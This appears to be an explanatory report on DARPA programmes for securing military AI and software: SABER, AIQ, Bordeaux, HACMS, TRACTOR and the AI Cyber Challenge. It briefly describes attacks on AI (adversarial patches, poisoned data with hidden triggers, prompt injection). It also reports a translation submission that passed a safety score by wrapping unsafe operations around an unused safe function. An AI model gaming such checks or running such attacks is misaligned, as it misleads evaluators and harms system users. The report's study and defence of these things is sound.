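SABER looks for vulnerabilities in military AI but does not try to fix them. In its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), DARPA told bidders that it wanted to assess vulnerabilities and was "not interested in defense", although Military & Aerospace Electronics announced BAE Systems' contract as help to "defend" military AI. The red team will tell the vehicle's developers what it learned, but someone else must pay for the repairs. DARPA hopes to pass the methods to the Pentagon's office for operational testing, an Army simulation and training office, and Cyber Command. It also told bidders that ways of attacking an adversary's AI-enabled drones were within scope, so the same toolkit may serve both parts of DARPA's mission, to prevent surprise and to create it.

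DARPA warned of a "limited budget", and the known contracts are small:

- BAE Systems received $3.9 million, according to SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), a reprint of the award notice.
- Lockheed Martin can receive up to $4.7 million by the end of January 2028, according to HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* (2026).
- Kitware, a software research company, has $4 million over two years to develop physical attacks, as Kitware (2026) announced.

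Together they come to about $12.6 million. The BAE and Lockheed contracts reimburse the companies' costs.

DARPA had expected to start work in November 2025, but the BAE and Lockheed contracts began in February 2026. If the 24-month schedule runs from then, the ground vehicle exercise started in June 2026 and will end in February 2027, and the drone exercise will follow in March. The public may never learn the results, because much of the work is classified as Secret and the teams doing it need DARPA's approval before they publish anything.

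### AIQ: mathematics instead of quizzes

SABER's field tests can reveal failures, but they can't show that a machine will work in a situation nobody has tried. AIQ (Artificial Intelligence Quantified) aims to find a way to predict whether it will. DARPA's programme page, *AIQ*, compares today's AI tests to the quizzes people give each other, and points out that a model may answer differently if someone rewords the question.

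DARPA's call for proposals, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), asks for predictions at three levels. At the simplest level, which concerns a single problem, researchers use a model's answers to some questions to predict how it will do on similar ones it has not seen. At the next level, they predict performance on a whole class of problems, such as logical reasoning in a particular field. At the hardest level, they work out which model design best suits a given class of problems, ideally before anyone has trained the model.

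Mathematicians develop the theories, and separate teams test the predictions on real models. No organization may do both. For single problems, a prediction must fall within 5% of the measured result. If a model answers 80% of the new questions correctly, for example, the theory should have predicted between 76% and 84%. The programme has two phases of 18 months each. It tests open models, such as Meta's Llama and Microsoft's small Phi-2, whose weights researchers can inspect. In contrast to SABER's secrecy, the call encourages teams to publish their software under open-source licences.

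The simple tank classifier shows what a guarantee against attack could look like. An attacker who may change each pixel by 0.02 can never move the score by more than 2. Any picture of a tank that scores above 2 is therefore safe from every attack within that limit, including attacks nobody has invented. AIQ's call lists a general version of this idea, Lipschitz continuity, among its promising methods. Lipschitz continuity limits how much a model's output can change for a given change in its input. For large models, however, the provable limit is often very loose. For example, a proof that the score cannot move by more than 500 is useless if the highest score is 10.

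Most of AIQ's targets concern average performance, which matters less against an enemy. A theory might correctly predict that a drone's model will recognize 95% of vehicles, but an opponent who discovers that the other 5% share a paint pattern can paint all their vehicles that way. AIQ is therefore mainly research on reliability, and it will improve security only if some of its guarantees also cover the worst case.

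Two AIQ contracts are public. Kitware won $3.7 million to build MAGNET, a toolkit for checking the mathematicians' predictions, according to Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025). SRI International, a non-profit research institute, received $1.8 million, according to SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025). DARPA has also given $1.8 million to researchers at the University of Maryland and New York University for closely related work. They want language models to resist prompt injection and give stable answers when a question is reworded, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award to Make AI*.

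Results so far are modest. In December 2025, Kitware presented a workshop paper on "evaluation cards", which record in advance what a developer claims about a system and under which conditions. At a machine learning conference in 2026, AIQ's program manager, Patrick Shafto, reviewed the program's first year. The abstract of his *Combining theory and benchmarks* mentions promising directions but no figures, and describes the field as having "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment".

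### Bordeaux: what the public notice contains

DARPA's public call for proposals, *Bordeaux* (2 March 2026), explains the programme's purpose in one sentence: "Bordeaux will research cyber security performance in AI." It also mentions AI models and AI hardware. "Cyber security performance" could mean how well AI systems withstand hackers, how well they perform as hackers or defenders, or both. The public text is unclear on this, so the programme may not be about protecting AI.

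The notice gives much more detail about procedure. After three months to set up secure facilities, the research would run in two 18-month phases. DARPA planned to make several awards, all as other transaction agreements for prototypes. Foreign organizations and individuals could not participate. Bidders also had to estimate the price of a further year of transition and discuss how their approach would work in its eventual users' operations, so DARPA already had particular users in mind.

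The technical requirements are in a classified addendum, along with further details of the two phases, instructions for describing tasks, and extra security rules that affect who may apply. The whole effort is a Top Secret special access programme, so even people with a Top Secret clearance need separate permission. Each bidder could nominate up to twelve US citizens to read the addendum, and they had to work in an accredited secure room. DARPA offered each organization one specially prepared laptop for writing its proposal. Keller reported in *March briefings set for top-secret program blending cyber security and artificial intelligence* that DARPA held even the introductory briefings at this level.

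These rules would make it hard for a university group that publishes its work, or a start-up with foreign engineers, to compete even if it had the best idea. Large defence contractors already have the secure rooms and cleared staff.

DARPA extended the deadline from 15 May to 12 June (Sweetspot, 2026). On 5 June it suspended the call and told bidders to stop work, according to G2Xchange's *Bordeaux Program Solicitation* (2026). DARPA cited a "system discrepancy" and left open whether it would resume the call or replace it.

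### Do companies neglect the military's problems?

DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), which introduced its new effort to bring together companies, universities and government, justifies this kind of spending by arguing that many AI problems important to national security "remain underexplored because they lack immediate commercial applications". This is true of only some problems involving attacks on AI.

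| Problem | Who works on it commercially | What differs on the battlefield |
|---|---|---|
| Altered inputs | Makers of driverless cars and face recognition | Enemies can use patches, decoys, lights and jammers against several sensors at once |
| Poisoned data and hidden triggers | Companies that train models on public data | An enemy can stage misleading scenes where the military collects its data |
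| Prompt injection | Every large company that sells AI assistants | Little, except that hostile intelligence services write some of the text |
| Predicting a model's performance | Developers of AI for medicine, finance and law | The next war may look unlike any earlier data |

The argument that the market leaves a gap is weakest for prompt injection. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI sell assistants that read email and browse the web, so they lose customers when an attack succeeds, and all three work on defences. Reliability also has obvious commercial value, and Kitware names manufacturing and medicine among AIQ's possible uses. In its report on AI Forge, DARPA (2026) treats security and reliability as problems where the military's interests overlap with those of the wider AI community. AIQ may still deserve public money, because companies tend to underinvest in mathematics that their competitors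 can use for free, but that argument applies to basic science in general.

The case for SABER's work is much stronger. A driverless taxi has to recognize a stop sign covered in stickers, but its maker does not expect an organized opponent with a jammer to look for the taxi's weaknesses every day. A military vehicle has to cope with such an opponent as well as with glare, dust and movement. Some conditions hinder the attacker. A patch that fools a camera from three metres may fail from thirty, or in the rain, and a vehicle with radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) may detect a problem. SABER's drones will probably have only ordinary and thermal cameras, so they have fewer ways to check their camera readings.

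The models also differ. DARPA told SABER's bidders to assume that a drone carries a small model that classifies what its sensors detect, and no large generative model. The biggest AI companies put most of their effort into large models in data centres, where they can watch for new attacks and install a defence for every customer within hours. A drone cannot receive a new defence while its radio link is jammed.

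Banks and email providers fight fraudsters who constantly change their methods, but these companies learn from millions of attempts. An army may not see a new method of attack until a battle where it matters, because a sensible enemy will not reveal it earlier.

A lack of skills does not seem to be the main problem, since IBM and Google contributed to GARD and DARPA received 51 bids for SABER. Companies will study attacks on military AI if someone pays them, but without DARPA or another military customer, few have a reason to do it or access to the vehicles. Total spending is harder to judge because Matheny's figure of less than one percent dates from 2019, before companies had language models to protect. DARPA's own commitment is also small for a problem it calls critical. The three known SABER contracts, spread over two years, add up to about 0.3% of its budget for 2026 alone.

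## What has DARPA funded to build software with fewer flaws?

DARPA has paid for two ways of keeping whole classes of flaws out of ordinary software. One is formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property. The other is rewriting old code in a language whose compiler (the tool that turns source code into a runnable program) rejects certain mistakes. The HACMS program put verified software into a helicopter, PROVERS is meant to make proof practical for ordinary engineers, and TRACTOR translates old code automatically.

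### One flaw or a whole class

If a programming language checks the length of every copy into memory, nobody has to find the places where a programmer left out the check. Suppose a program copies text into memory in 400 places, and 12 of them lack a length check. A team with good tools for finding and patching flaws, the kind DARPA sought in its AI Cyber Challenge, might repair ten. It would miss the other two, and next week's changes might add another.

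*TRACTOR*, DARPA's official page for the programme, describes a consensus among software engineers that "it's not enough to rely on bug-finding tools" for memory errors. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues for proving that software has no such flaws instead of patching them one after another. Galois is a DARPA contractor that sells formal verification, so it has an interest in this argument, but the scale of the problem supports it. Roughly 70% of the reported vulnerabilities in critical systems such as Windows and Google's Chrome browser involve memory errors, according to *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*, a talk by TRACTOR's programme manager (Wallach, 2026).

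### A proof about one line of code

The following function, in the programming language C, stores a letter in a name that has room for 64 letters. C numbers the positions from 0 to 63.

```c
void put(char *name, int i, char c) {
    if (i >= 0 && i < 64)
        name[i] = c;
}
```

A proof starts from a precondition, which must be true before the function runs. Here, the precondition is that `name` points to 64 places in memory that the program may write to. The postcondition, which must be true afterwards, is that if i was between 0 and 63, place i holds the letter c and nothing else in memory has changed.

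If the check fails, the function writes nothing, so memory is unchanged. If it succeeds, i is at least 0 and less than 64. That place exists by the precondition, and the function writes c there and nowhere else. The postcondition holds in both cases, so it holds for every possible value of i, about 4.3 billion values on most computers.

Now suppose the programmer types `i <= 64` by mistake. The function then writes outside the name only when i = 64, so tests with i = 5, 63 and 100 all pass. The proof fails because the checker has to show that every i up to 64 is at most 63.

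### HACMS and the helicopter

DARPA launched High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) in 2012 to find out whether such proofs could protect real vehicles from hackers. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) give the fullest account in *The HACMS program*. Two of the three worked at DARPA, so this is an insiders' account, but the tests they describe gave the attackers a lot of help.

Researchers developed their methods on vehicles that everyone in the programme could study, and companies then applied those methods to restricted vehicles. The aircraft were a small commercial quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself or carry up to two pilots. The ground vehicles were a small robot and a self-driving heavy truck, according to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*, a page by the research group behind some of the software.

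Before the researchers changed anything, a red team of professional hackers spent six weeks with the vehicles, their documentation and their source code, and found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. The hackers could connect to the quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and then fly the aircraft themselves.

The researchers had 16 months to rebuild the quadcopter's software. They wrote much of it in Ivory, a language that Galois had designed to produce only memory-safe C code, and ended up with about 80,000 lines. They proved three things about the result:

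- The software is memory safe, so attacks that rely on writing outside the permitted memory do not work.
- The quadcopter discards any message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials.
- Every valid message that reaches the quadcopter eventually takes effect on its motors.

The red team then had another six weeks to break in, again with all the source code and design documents, but this time it failed. It was not allowed to touch the quadcopter or attack its hardware, because DARPA was most worried about remote attacks, which can hit many vehicles at once.

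Military vehicles usually contain old software that is too expensive to replace, so the second phase of HACMS added some. The researchers relied on seL4, a microkernel, the very small core of an operating system that controls what each program may do with memory and devices. A team at the Australian research centre NICTA had already proved that seL4's code does what its specification requires. The existence of seL4, which DARPA had not invented, helped persuade the agency that HACMS could work.

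The seL4 kernel split the quadcopter's mission computer into two sealed partitions. One held the verified software, including everything that communicated with the ground. The other ran ordinary Linux and an unverified camera program. DARPA gave the red team administrator rights inside the Linux partition, as if it had already broken in, so the team could run any code there.

The red team destroyed the quadcopter's camera program but could not get out of that program's partition or disturb the flight, even when attacking from on board during flight. Boeing arranged the Little Bird helicopter's software in a similar way, and the red team failed there too. The safety pilot noticed no difference in how the helicopter handled.

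At the DEF CON hacker convention, DARPA showed how attackers could enter an ordinary quadcopter through its camera, overwrite the encryption keys that protected its radio link, and fly it back to their own base, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*. Hackers at the convention could not do this to the HACMS version.

In the last phase, the researchers added a verified geofence, which overrides other software to keep the aircraft inside a set area. Neither malware loaded by a disloyal mechanic nor a camera that arrived infected could make the Little Bird leave that area.

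One red team's failure over six weeks would be weak evidence alone, since a better team might have succeeded. The proofs strengthen that evidence because they rule out whole kinds of attack, no matter who attempts them. The tests mainly checked whether the proofs' assumptions held on real machines. They also showed that verifying only a small part of a vehicle's software can make the vehicle much safer, provided that part limits what the rest can do.

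### What the proof of seL4 cost

seL4 has about 10,000 lines of C. Its developers needed two person-years to design and write it, 11 to prove it correct, and another nine to improve the tools they used, as Fisher and her colleagues report. The usual figure of 20 person-years, which *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) also gives, matches the proof and the tools together. The proof came to 480,000 lines, or 48 for each line of code, and took specialists roughly two hours per line of code.

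Other projects took less work. CompCert, a verified C compiler, took three person-years, partly because it is easier to define a correct compiler (the output must do what the input does) than a correct kernel. But few people had the necessary skills. A 2006 estimate put the number of formal methods experts worldwide below 5,000.

Fisher and colleagues concluded from this experience that developers should not try to verify all of a system's code, and should not verify code that already exists. Writing a program and its proof together is much easier, because the programmer can avoid designs that are hard to reason about. Verification was therefore poorly suited to the billions of lines of code already in use.

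### Memory safety in C and Rust

Much of that existing code is in C, which dates from the 1970s. DARPA (2024) noted when it announced TRACTOR that the Pentagon's long-lived systems depend on such languages to an unusual degree. C lets a program write anywhere in its memory and trusts the programmer to have checked. This fragment, a variation on one of Wallach's examples, asks for a password:

```c
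char typed[8];
int ok = 0;
strcpy(typed, input);
if (strcmp(typed, "secret7") == 0) ok = 1;
if (ok) puts("Welcome!");
```

The third line copies the user's input into `typed` without checking its length, though `typed` has room for only eight characters. If the compiler has placed `ok` directly after `typed`, the ninth character of a longer input overwrites `ok`. The comparison with the real password fails, but `ok` is no longer zero, so the program lets the intruder in.

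In Rust, a newer language, a piece of text carries its own length and gets as much memory as it needs. When a program uses a numbered place in a list, Rust checks that the place exists and stops the program if it does not. Each piece of memory also has one owner, and the compiler rejects code that might use the memory after the owner has given it up. A programmer can switch off some of these protections by marking code as "unsafe", which is sometimes necessary to control hardware or exchange data with C.

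Rust does not prevent every failure. A Rust program can still stop when a value it needs is missing, an error that Wallach links to an outage at the internet company Cloudflare in November 2025. A Rust version of the password program would still contain the password in its code, where anyone with a copy could look for it.

### TRACTOR: translating C into Rust

Wallach cites an industry estimate that rewriting a billion lines of code would cost $1 trillion, or $1,000 a line. TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust) aims to automate this work and produce code as good as a skilled Rust programmer's. Six teams started in June 2025. One team, from four universities including Wisconsin–Madison and Berkeley, received $5 million (Barrett-Wilt, 2025, *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future*).

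Tools for translating C into Rust already existed, but they copied C's structure so literally that most of Rust's protection was lost. *ORBIT* (2026), a paper on a rival translator, tested one of these tools, C2Rust, on 24 programs. Fifteen of the translations compiled, and on average about 70% of their lines were unsafe. Language models write more natural Rust but make unpredictable mistakes, as *CRISP & CLEAR*, Galois' description of its own TRACTOR project, notes. The teams therefore combine models with conventional program analysis in different proportions.

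Intel's team uses a model to translate one function or data structure at a time, while ordinary software selects the model's input and determines where its output goes. A line at the top of each file forbids unsafe code. If the compiler rejects a translation, the model makes another attempt.

*TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026) explains how MIT Lincoln Laboratory tests the teams' tools. The laboratory runs each C program and its translation on the same inputs and compares what they print, the files they change and the codes they return. The teams see some of the programs six months early but don't see others before the evaluation. The laboratory also scores safety, speed and how natural the Rust is. It counts unsafe operations with a modified compiler but still has to read the code, because in at least one case a team had produced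 a safe function that the program never used, and an unsafe wrapper around it performed all the operations.

The first set of programs used features of C that map fairly easily onto Rust. The teams' average pass rate was 82.2%, ranging from 48.0% to 98.7%, according to figures from DARPA's evaluation that *ORBIT* quotes. The second set is harder and includes programs that share and release memory in complicated ways. Intel published its own results on 80 of these programs in August 2026, in Arvinte and Cornelius (2026), *IDEAS for TRACTOR*:

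| Model | Programs that passed every test at the first attempt | After the model saw test results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63 of 80 | 70 of 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73 of 80 | 75 of 80 |

The first column better indicates how a model would perform on unfamiliar code, because a model given test results may fit its program to those tests. The programs are also small, at most 3,000 lines each.

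In its larger experiment, Intel translated about 112,000 lines from libgit2, a library for tracking changes to code. The team withheld the library's tests to see how hard the result would be to repair. The translation compiled without any unsafe code, but several commands crashed, and the model had left some file operations as empty placeholders. A developer working with an AI assistant then spent eight hours and about $6.50 on repairs. After that, the official benchmark script for libgit2's command-line program ran without crashing, and one command gave exactly the right output. Intel's figure of 55 cents for each of 4,600 pieces puts the cost of the translation itself at about $2,500, or just over two cents a line. That is far less than $1,000, but it leaves out most of the work of checking whether the new program behaves like the old one.

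That work may be the larger part. In *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, Hassnain (2026) examined the published output of 11 AI translators, separately from TRACTOR's evaluation, and found 160 defects, with at least one from every translator. Of these, 93 were wrong answers or crashes on ordinary inputs. In one translation, a standard tool that should print the last three bytes of a file printed the last three lines.

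The translators' own checks had accepted 86 faulty translations. In 81 of them, the check had never compared the two programs on an input that would reveal the fault. One system used a mathematical checking tool but was set up so that the tool never reached the comparison for 21 of the faulty programs. Hassnain also planted errors to measure his own tests. The tests caught 20% to 91% of these errors, depending on the system, so there are probably more defects than he found.

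A compiler can confirm that a Rust program is memory safe, but there is no equally reliable way to check that it still does what the original C program did. Old code often has few tests and no written specification. Intel has had some success using an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, to write the missing tests. On 68 small libraries, the tests covered an average of 88% of the code's branches and cost an average of about $13 per library. Wallach judges a translation by whether a team would abandon its old C code for it, which he calls "a high bar".

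### PROVERS and the military's reluctance

Through PROVERS (Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems), DARPA is trying to reduce the need for specialists. Its teams are building proof tools into the ordinary process companies use to write, test and update software. The tools are meant to guide engineers towards designs that are easy to prove, explain failed proofs in terms engineers understand, and repair proofs when the code changes.

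Code changes are a large part of the problem. Suppose a developer extends the names in the earlier example to 128 letters and changes the check, but one part of the program still reserves only 64 places. The old proof no longer works, and somebody has to find out whether the proof is out of date or the program is wrong. Without good tools, this work takes an expert, and few companies will wait a month for one before each release.

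Engineers will use a check if it is quick enough. By 2017 Facebook's Infer tool was analysing each proposed change to the company's apps in under ten minutes, and developers had to deal with any problem it found before their change was accepted. To run that fast, it proved only that the code was free of two common kinds of error. PROVERS has to offer stronger guarantees without becoming much slower or harder to use.

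The armed services have been slow to adopt even finished tools. DARPA reports that HACMS software has moved into parts of the government and defence and commercial companies. But in *DARPA touts ‘formal methods’ for nipping cyber disasters in the bud*, Albon (2025) reports that DARPA officials were still urging Pentagon managers to take up the agency's "idling" tools in February 2025, about eight years after the helicopter tests. Some had entered official weapons programmes, but adoption was limited. Kathleen Fisher, by then head of DARPA's information office, blamed "learned helplessness", saying that managers had come to believe flaws were inevitable and paid billions to fix them after attacks.

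Managers' incentives explain much of this. A manager who pays for proof goes over budget this year, while the benefit is an attack that never happens, perhaps after the manager has left. Even an impressive demonstration does not make military contracts require proofs. Fisher and her HACMS colleagues had hoped for such a requirement, because companies would then have to learn the skills and could reuse them in products such as insulin pumps.

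The most prominent adopter so far is the Air Force, which agreed in 2025 to use formal methods in its programme for the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, according to DARPA. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Air Force Reaper Drones to Test New Anti-Hacking Software* reports the argument that proof costs more at first but nearly eliminates debugging later. That is too optimistic, since a proof rules out only errors that would violate the specific property it proves. The Reaper could still provide a record of costs and savings on an aircraft already in service, which the case for adoption lacks.

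### Proofs written by AI

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, published machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's Claude wrote the proofs, which run to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*). In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs, including some that had gone unnoticed for years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

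Writing proofs suits language models because a mistake does little harm. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that a small, trustworthy program checks each proof and rejects a bad one, so the model can try again. This means people don't have to trust the model or read millions of lines.

The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software, and each already had small test programs that pass generated inputs to its functions. Claude proved that these programs would end normally on every input below a certain size, not just on those a fuzzer has time to try. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the exact limits, which show how much the result differs from seL4's:

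| | seL4 | The 123 libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The kernel does what its specification requires and keeps programs apart | The test program ends without a crash, memory error or failed internal check |
| Code covered | The whole kernel, about 10,000 lines of C | Whatever compiled code 239 test entry points can reach |
| Conditions | The hardware works as assumed | Inputs under 64 MB, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and Linux |
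| Human effort | About 20 person-years, including work on tools | Claude wrote the proofs |

Dividing 20 person-years by 123 would therefore be misleading. It is much easier to prove that a calculator never crashes than that it always adds correctly. But the libraries were existing code that nobody had designed to make proofs easier, and the HACMS researchers had advised against trying to verify such code. AI has made that advice out of date for this narrower kind of property. It also strengthens the case for PROVERS, whose engineers could leave much of the proof writing to a model.

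### What a proof leaves out

The most common gap is a specification that omits something important. A library that decodes pictures could be proven never to crash and still turn every photograph upside down. The 239 entry points also limit what the proofs cover. If a compression library's test program only unpacks files, the proof does not apply to the code that packs them. An application may also call the library in ways that no test program does. As AI makes proofs easier to produce, more of the work will be deciding what to prove.

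Proofs also depend on a model of the machine. HACMS assumed that the hardware was correct, and no proof about software can stop an enemy from jamming a drone's radio. Rust does not prevent attacks that deduce secrets from a processor's timing. Researchers who tested compilers with random programs found 325 bugs, including some in CompCert. The CompCert bugs were in a part its proof did not cover and in its description of the hardware. After six years of computing time, the researchers had found no wrong output from CompCert's verified part.

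Most proofs don't cover what people do. The HACMS quadcopter provably acts on every valid message it receives, so a thief with the operator's credentials could control it. The XZ Utils backdoor could work without crashing anything or misusing memory. A proof could have exposed it only if someone had specified which keys may be used to log in, then checked that property on the finished software, including every library it loads.

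## How did the AI Cyber Challenge work, and what did it show?

Rewriting or verifying old software is slow, and people will go on using most of it unchanged in the meantime. DARPA has therefore also run two contests to encourage teams to build cyber reasoning systems, programs that find, confirm and patch vulnerabilities in existing code without human help. The contests were the Cyber Grand Challenge (2014 to 2016) and the AI Cyber Challenge (2023 to 2025).

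### The Cyber Grand Challenge

Seven machines played a hacking game called Capture the Flag for more than eight hours in the final of the Cyber Grand Challenge, held in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. Each machine had to repair flaws in its own software while looking for weaknesses in its opponents'. The organizers had written the software for the contest, so nobody had analyzed it before.

Mayhem, a machine from the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize. DARPA's director, Arati Prabhakar, said she could think of no better way to prevent technological surprise than to develop systems that find and fix flaws at machine speed (DARPA, 2016). The organizers of a hacking contest for humans then invited Mayhem to compete. The program manager, Mike Walker, predicted that "any finish for the machine save last place would be shocking".

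The machines in the 2016 contest worked on simplified compiled programs in an operating system that DARPA had created for the event, rather than on everyday software. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), the winning team's report on the later AI Cyber Challenge, calls the 2016 contest a proof of concept on "a contrived computer architecture".

### Seven finalists and 63 planted flaws

DARPA announced the AI Cyber Challenge in August 2023 and ran it with ARPA-H, a federal agency for health research. Unlike in DARPA's 2016 contest, the systems worked on real open-source projects written in C and Java, had the source code, and did not attack each other. They could also use commercial language models, which were not available in 2016.

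Forty-two teams entered. For the semifinal in August 2024, the organizers planted 59 flaws in five projects, including the Linux kernel and the web server Nginx. Andrew Carney, the program manager, reported in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* that the systems together found 22 of these flaws and patched 15. According to DARPA, they also found one real flaw in the database program SQLite. Seven teams reached the final. Theori, a security company with staff in the United States and South Korea, announced in *Winning the AIxCC Qualification Round* (2024) that it had the highest score.

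The final began on 26 June 2025 and lasted about 143 hours. When it started, the organizers cut off the teams' access to their own systems, so nobody could restart a program that crashed. Each system could use up to $85,000 of computing on Microsoft's Azure cloud and $50,000 of language model services. It could use the internet only to reach the models and the contest's server, and to download components needed to build the software.

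*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a systematic study of the contest by several competitors and organizers, describes the 48 scored challenges. The challenges came from 24 projects, ranging from a photo library with 16,000 lines of code to Wireshark, a network analysis tool with 4.9 million. Some of the projects handle medical records or images, and one was XZ Utils, the package that had a backdoor in 2024.

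In 16 challenges, a system had 12 hours to search a whole program, as a maintainer might before a new release. In the other 32, it had six hours to examine a recent change to the code. The organizers planted 63 flaws, 40 in C code and 23 in Java. They wrote most of these by hand, drawing on old flaws, so that a language model could not just reproduce answers from its training data. Eight of the 48 challenges contained no planted flaw, and a system could score in those only by finding one that was already in the code.

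Every scored challenge came with harnesses, small test programs that pass an input to one part of the software. A flaw counted only if an input to a harness caused a crash or a similar visible failure, such as running out of time. This rule made answers easy to check, but it excluded flaws that do harm without causing such a failure, such as a backdoor that accepts an attacker's login key, as the one in XZ did.

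### How a flaw earned points

DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) lists four kinds of submission that could score.

| Submission | What the system had to provide | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability | An input that reliably triggers the flaw | 2 |
| Patch | A change that removes the flaw and passes the project's tests | 6 |
| Report assessment | A verdict on whether a report of a flaw is true | 1 |
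| Bundle | A correct link between submissions about the same flaw | 7 |

The organizers sent out 13 reports that imitated the warnings maintainers get from scanning tools. Many of those warnings are false alarms, and five of the reports were wrong.

The first three kinds of submission lost value over time. The organizers multiplied their points by

τ = 0.5 + (time left) / (2 × total time)

so an immediate answer earned full points and a last-minute one earned half. They then multiplied a system's total for each challenge by an accuracy factor:

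A = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

Here r is the share of the system's submissions on that challenge that were correct. Duplicate proofs did not affect r, but duplicate patches counted as wrong.

Suppose a 12-hour challenge contains a flaw in the code that reads a user's name. Three hours into the challenge, a system submits a very long name that crashes the program. Nine hours remain, so τ is 0.875 and this proof of the flaw earns 1.75 points. Six hours into the challenge, the system submits a patch. τ is now 0.75, so the patch earns 4.5 points.

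In the fourth hour, with eight hours left, the organizers had also sent a true report of this flaw. A report's time factor starts when the report arrives. The system confirms the report four hours later, halfway through the remaining time, and earns 0.75 points. It then bundles the proof, the patch and the confirmed report. The bundle earns 6.125 points, which is half the combined value of the proof and the patch, plus 3 points for the link to the report. The total is 13.125 out of a possible 16.

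If the system made one wrong submission as well as these four correct ones, r would be 0.8 and it would lose only 0.02 points. With four wrong submissions, half of its total, it would lose 6% of its points and keep 12.3. With sixteen, it would keep 7.7. The accuracy factor was therefore lenient, whereas a maintainer who received a useless patch for every good one would probably stop reading them.

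Mistakes in a patch or a bundle could lower the score much more. If the patch in the example did not stop the crash, it would earn no points, the bundle's value would become negative, and the system would finish with about 1.5 points.

The organizers also tested each patch against every input that any team had found for the same flaw. Suppose one team crashed a program with an 80-letter name and another crashed it with a 200-letter name. A patch that rejects only names of exactly 80 letters would pass the first team's own check but fail the contest's. Trail of Bits, one of the finalists, explains in *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025) that this rule rewarded patches that fixed the cause of a flaw instead of filtering out one input.

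### How fuzzing and a language model work together

One of the planted flaws was in PDFBox, a Java library for reading PDF files, in code that runs only after the input is decompressed. A fuzzer that makes random changes to a compressed file usually damages it, so the program rejects the file before reaching the flaw. A language model can read the code, work out which contents would trigger the flaw, and write a short Python script that creates those contents and compresses them correctly.

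A language model is much slower than a fuzzer, which can try huge numbers of inputs while the model works on one. Most finalists therefore used both, roughly as follows:

1. The system builds the software with checking tools called sanitizers, which stop a program when it does something forbidden, such as reading outside its permitted memory.
2. A language model reads each harness and writes scripts that generate plausible first inputs. The fuzzer starts from these.
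3. When the fuzzer stops reaching new code, the model looks at the condition that blocks it and tries to write an input that satisfies it.
4. The model also searches the code for suspicious places and tries to trigger each one. Its failed attempts go to the fuzzer, which may turn a near miss into a crash.
5. The system repeats each crash to confirm it, discards duplicates and submits the rest.
6. A patching program gives a model the crash report and lets it look up related code. It then rebuilds the software with the model's patch, runs the crashing input and the project's tests again, and returns any errors to the model for another attempt.

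The teams disagreed about how much of this work to give to the model. In *AIxCC finals* (2025), Trail of Bits described the choice as one between replacing traditional tools and supplementing them.

Team Atlanta, from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, added any technique that found something its other techniques missed. Its system, Atlantis, ran several fuzzers side by side and shared useful inputs among them, because each did well on different kinds of code. It had separate bug-finding modules for C, for Java and for both languages. It also had eight patching agents of different designs and accepted the first valid patch any of them produced. The team planned to use about 1,500 processor cores for each whole-program challenge and 3,000 for each challenge about a recent code change.

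Atlantis's module for both languages relied heavily on language models to write its inputs. According to the contest's incomplete logs, the module produced 84 of the 118 Atlantis inputs that passed the organizers' automatic checks.

Trail of Bits, a small security company in New York, divided the work into fixed steps and used a language model only where ordinary tools did poorly. Its *DEFCON AIxCC Stage Talk* gives this as a guiding principle. The company avoided the most expensive models because it thought cheaper ones could handle a well-defined step. Its system, Buttercup, used separate agents to find a flaw's cause, write the patch and learn from failed attempts. Trail of Bits (2025) reported that Buttercup submitted the longest patch in the contest, at over 300 lines, and also scored with a one-line patch.

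Theori relied most on language models. In *Building Effective LLM Agents*, the company describes a "fuzzing-first" design as natural but limited. In such a design, a fuzzer finds the crashes and a model only writes the patches. Theori's system, RoboDuck, began with a list of suspected flaws from language models and a conventional code checker. It ranked them cheaply by the probability a model gave to the answer that each suspicion was correct. Other agents then tried to reach the suspicious code and trigger the flaw. RoboDuck also ran fuzzers, but Theori (2025) stressed that it could prove a flaw without them. After 45 minutes without proof, RoboDuck could still submit a patch if its earlier patches had done well.

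### What the systems found

The seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Early reports, such as Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble*, gave the shares as 77% and 61% because DARPA had first announced 70 planted flaws. It later corrected the total to 63, but the numbers found and patched did not change. DARPA also wrote in the corrected announcement that the teams patched 68% of the flaws they identified, but that figure is the share of all 63 planted flaws. The teams patched 80% of the 54 flaws they found.

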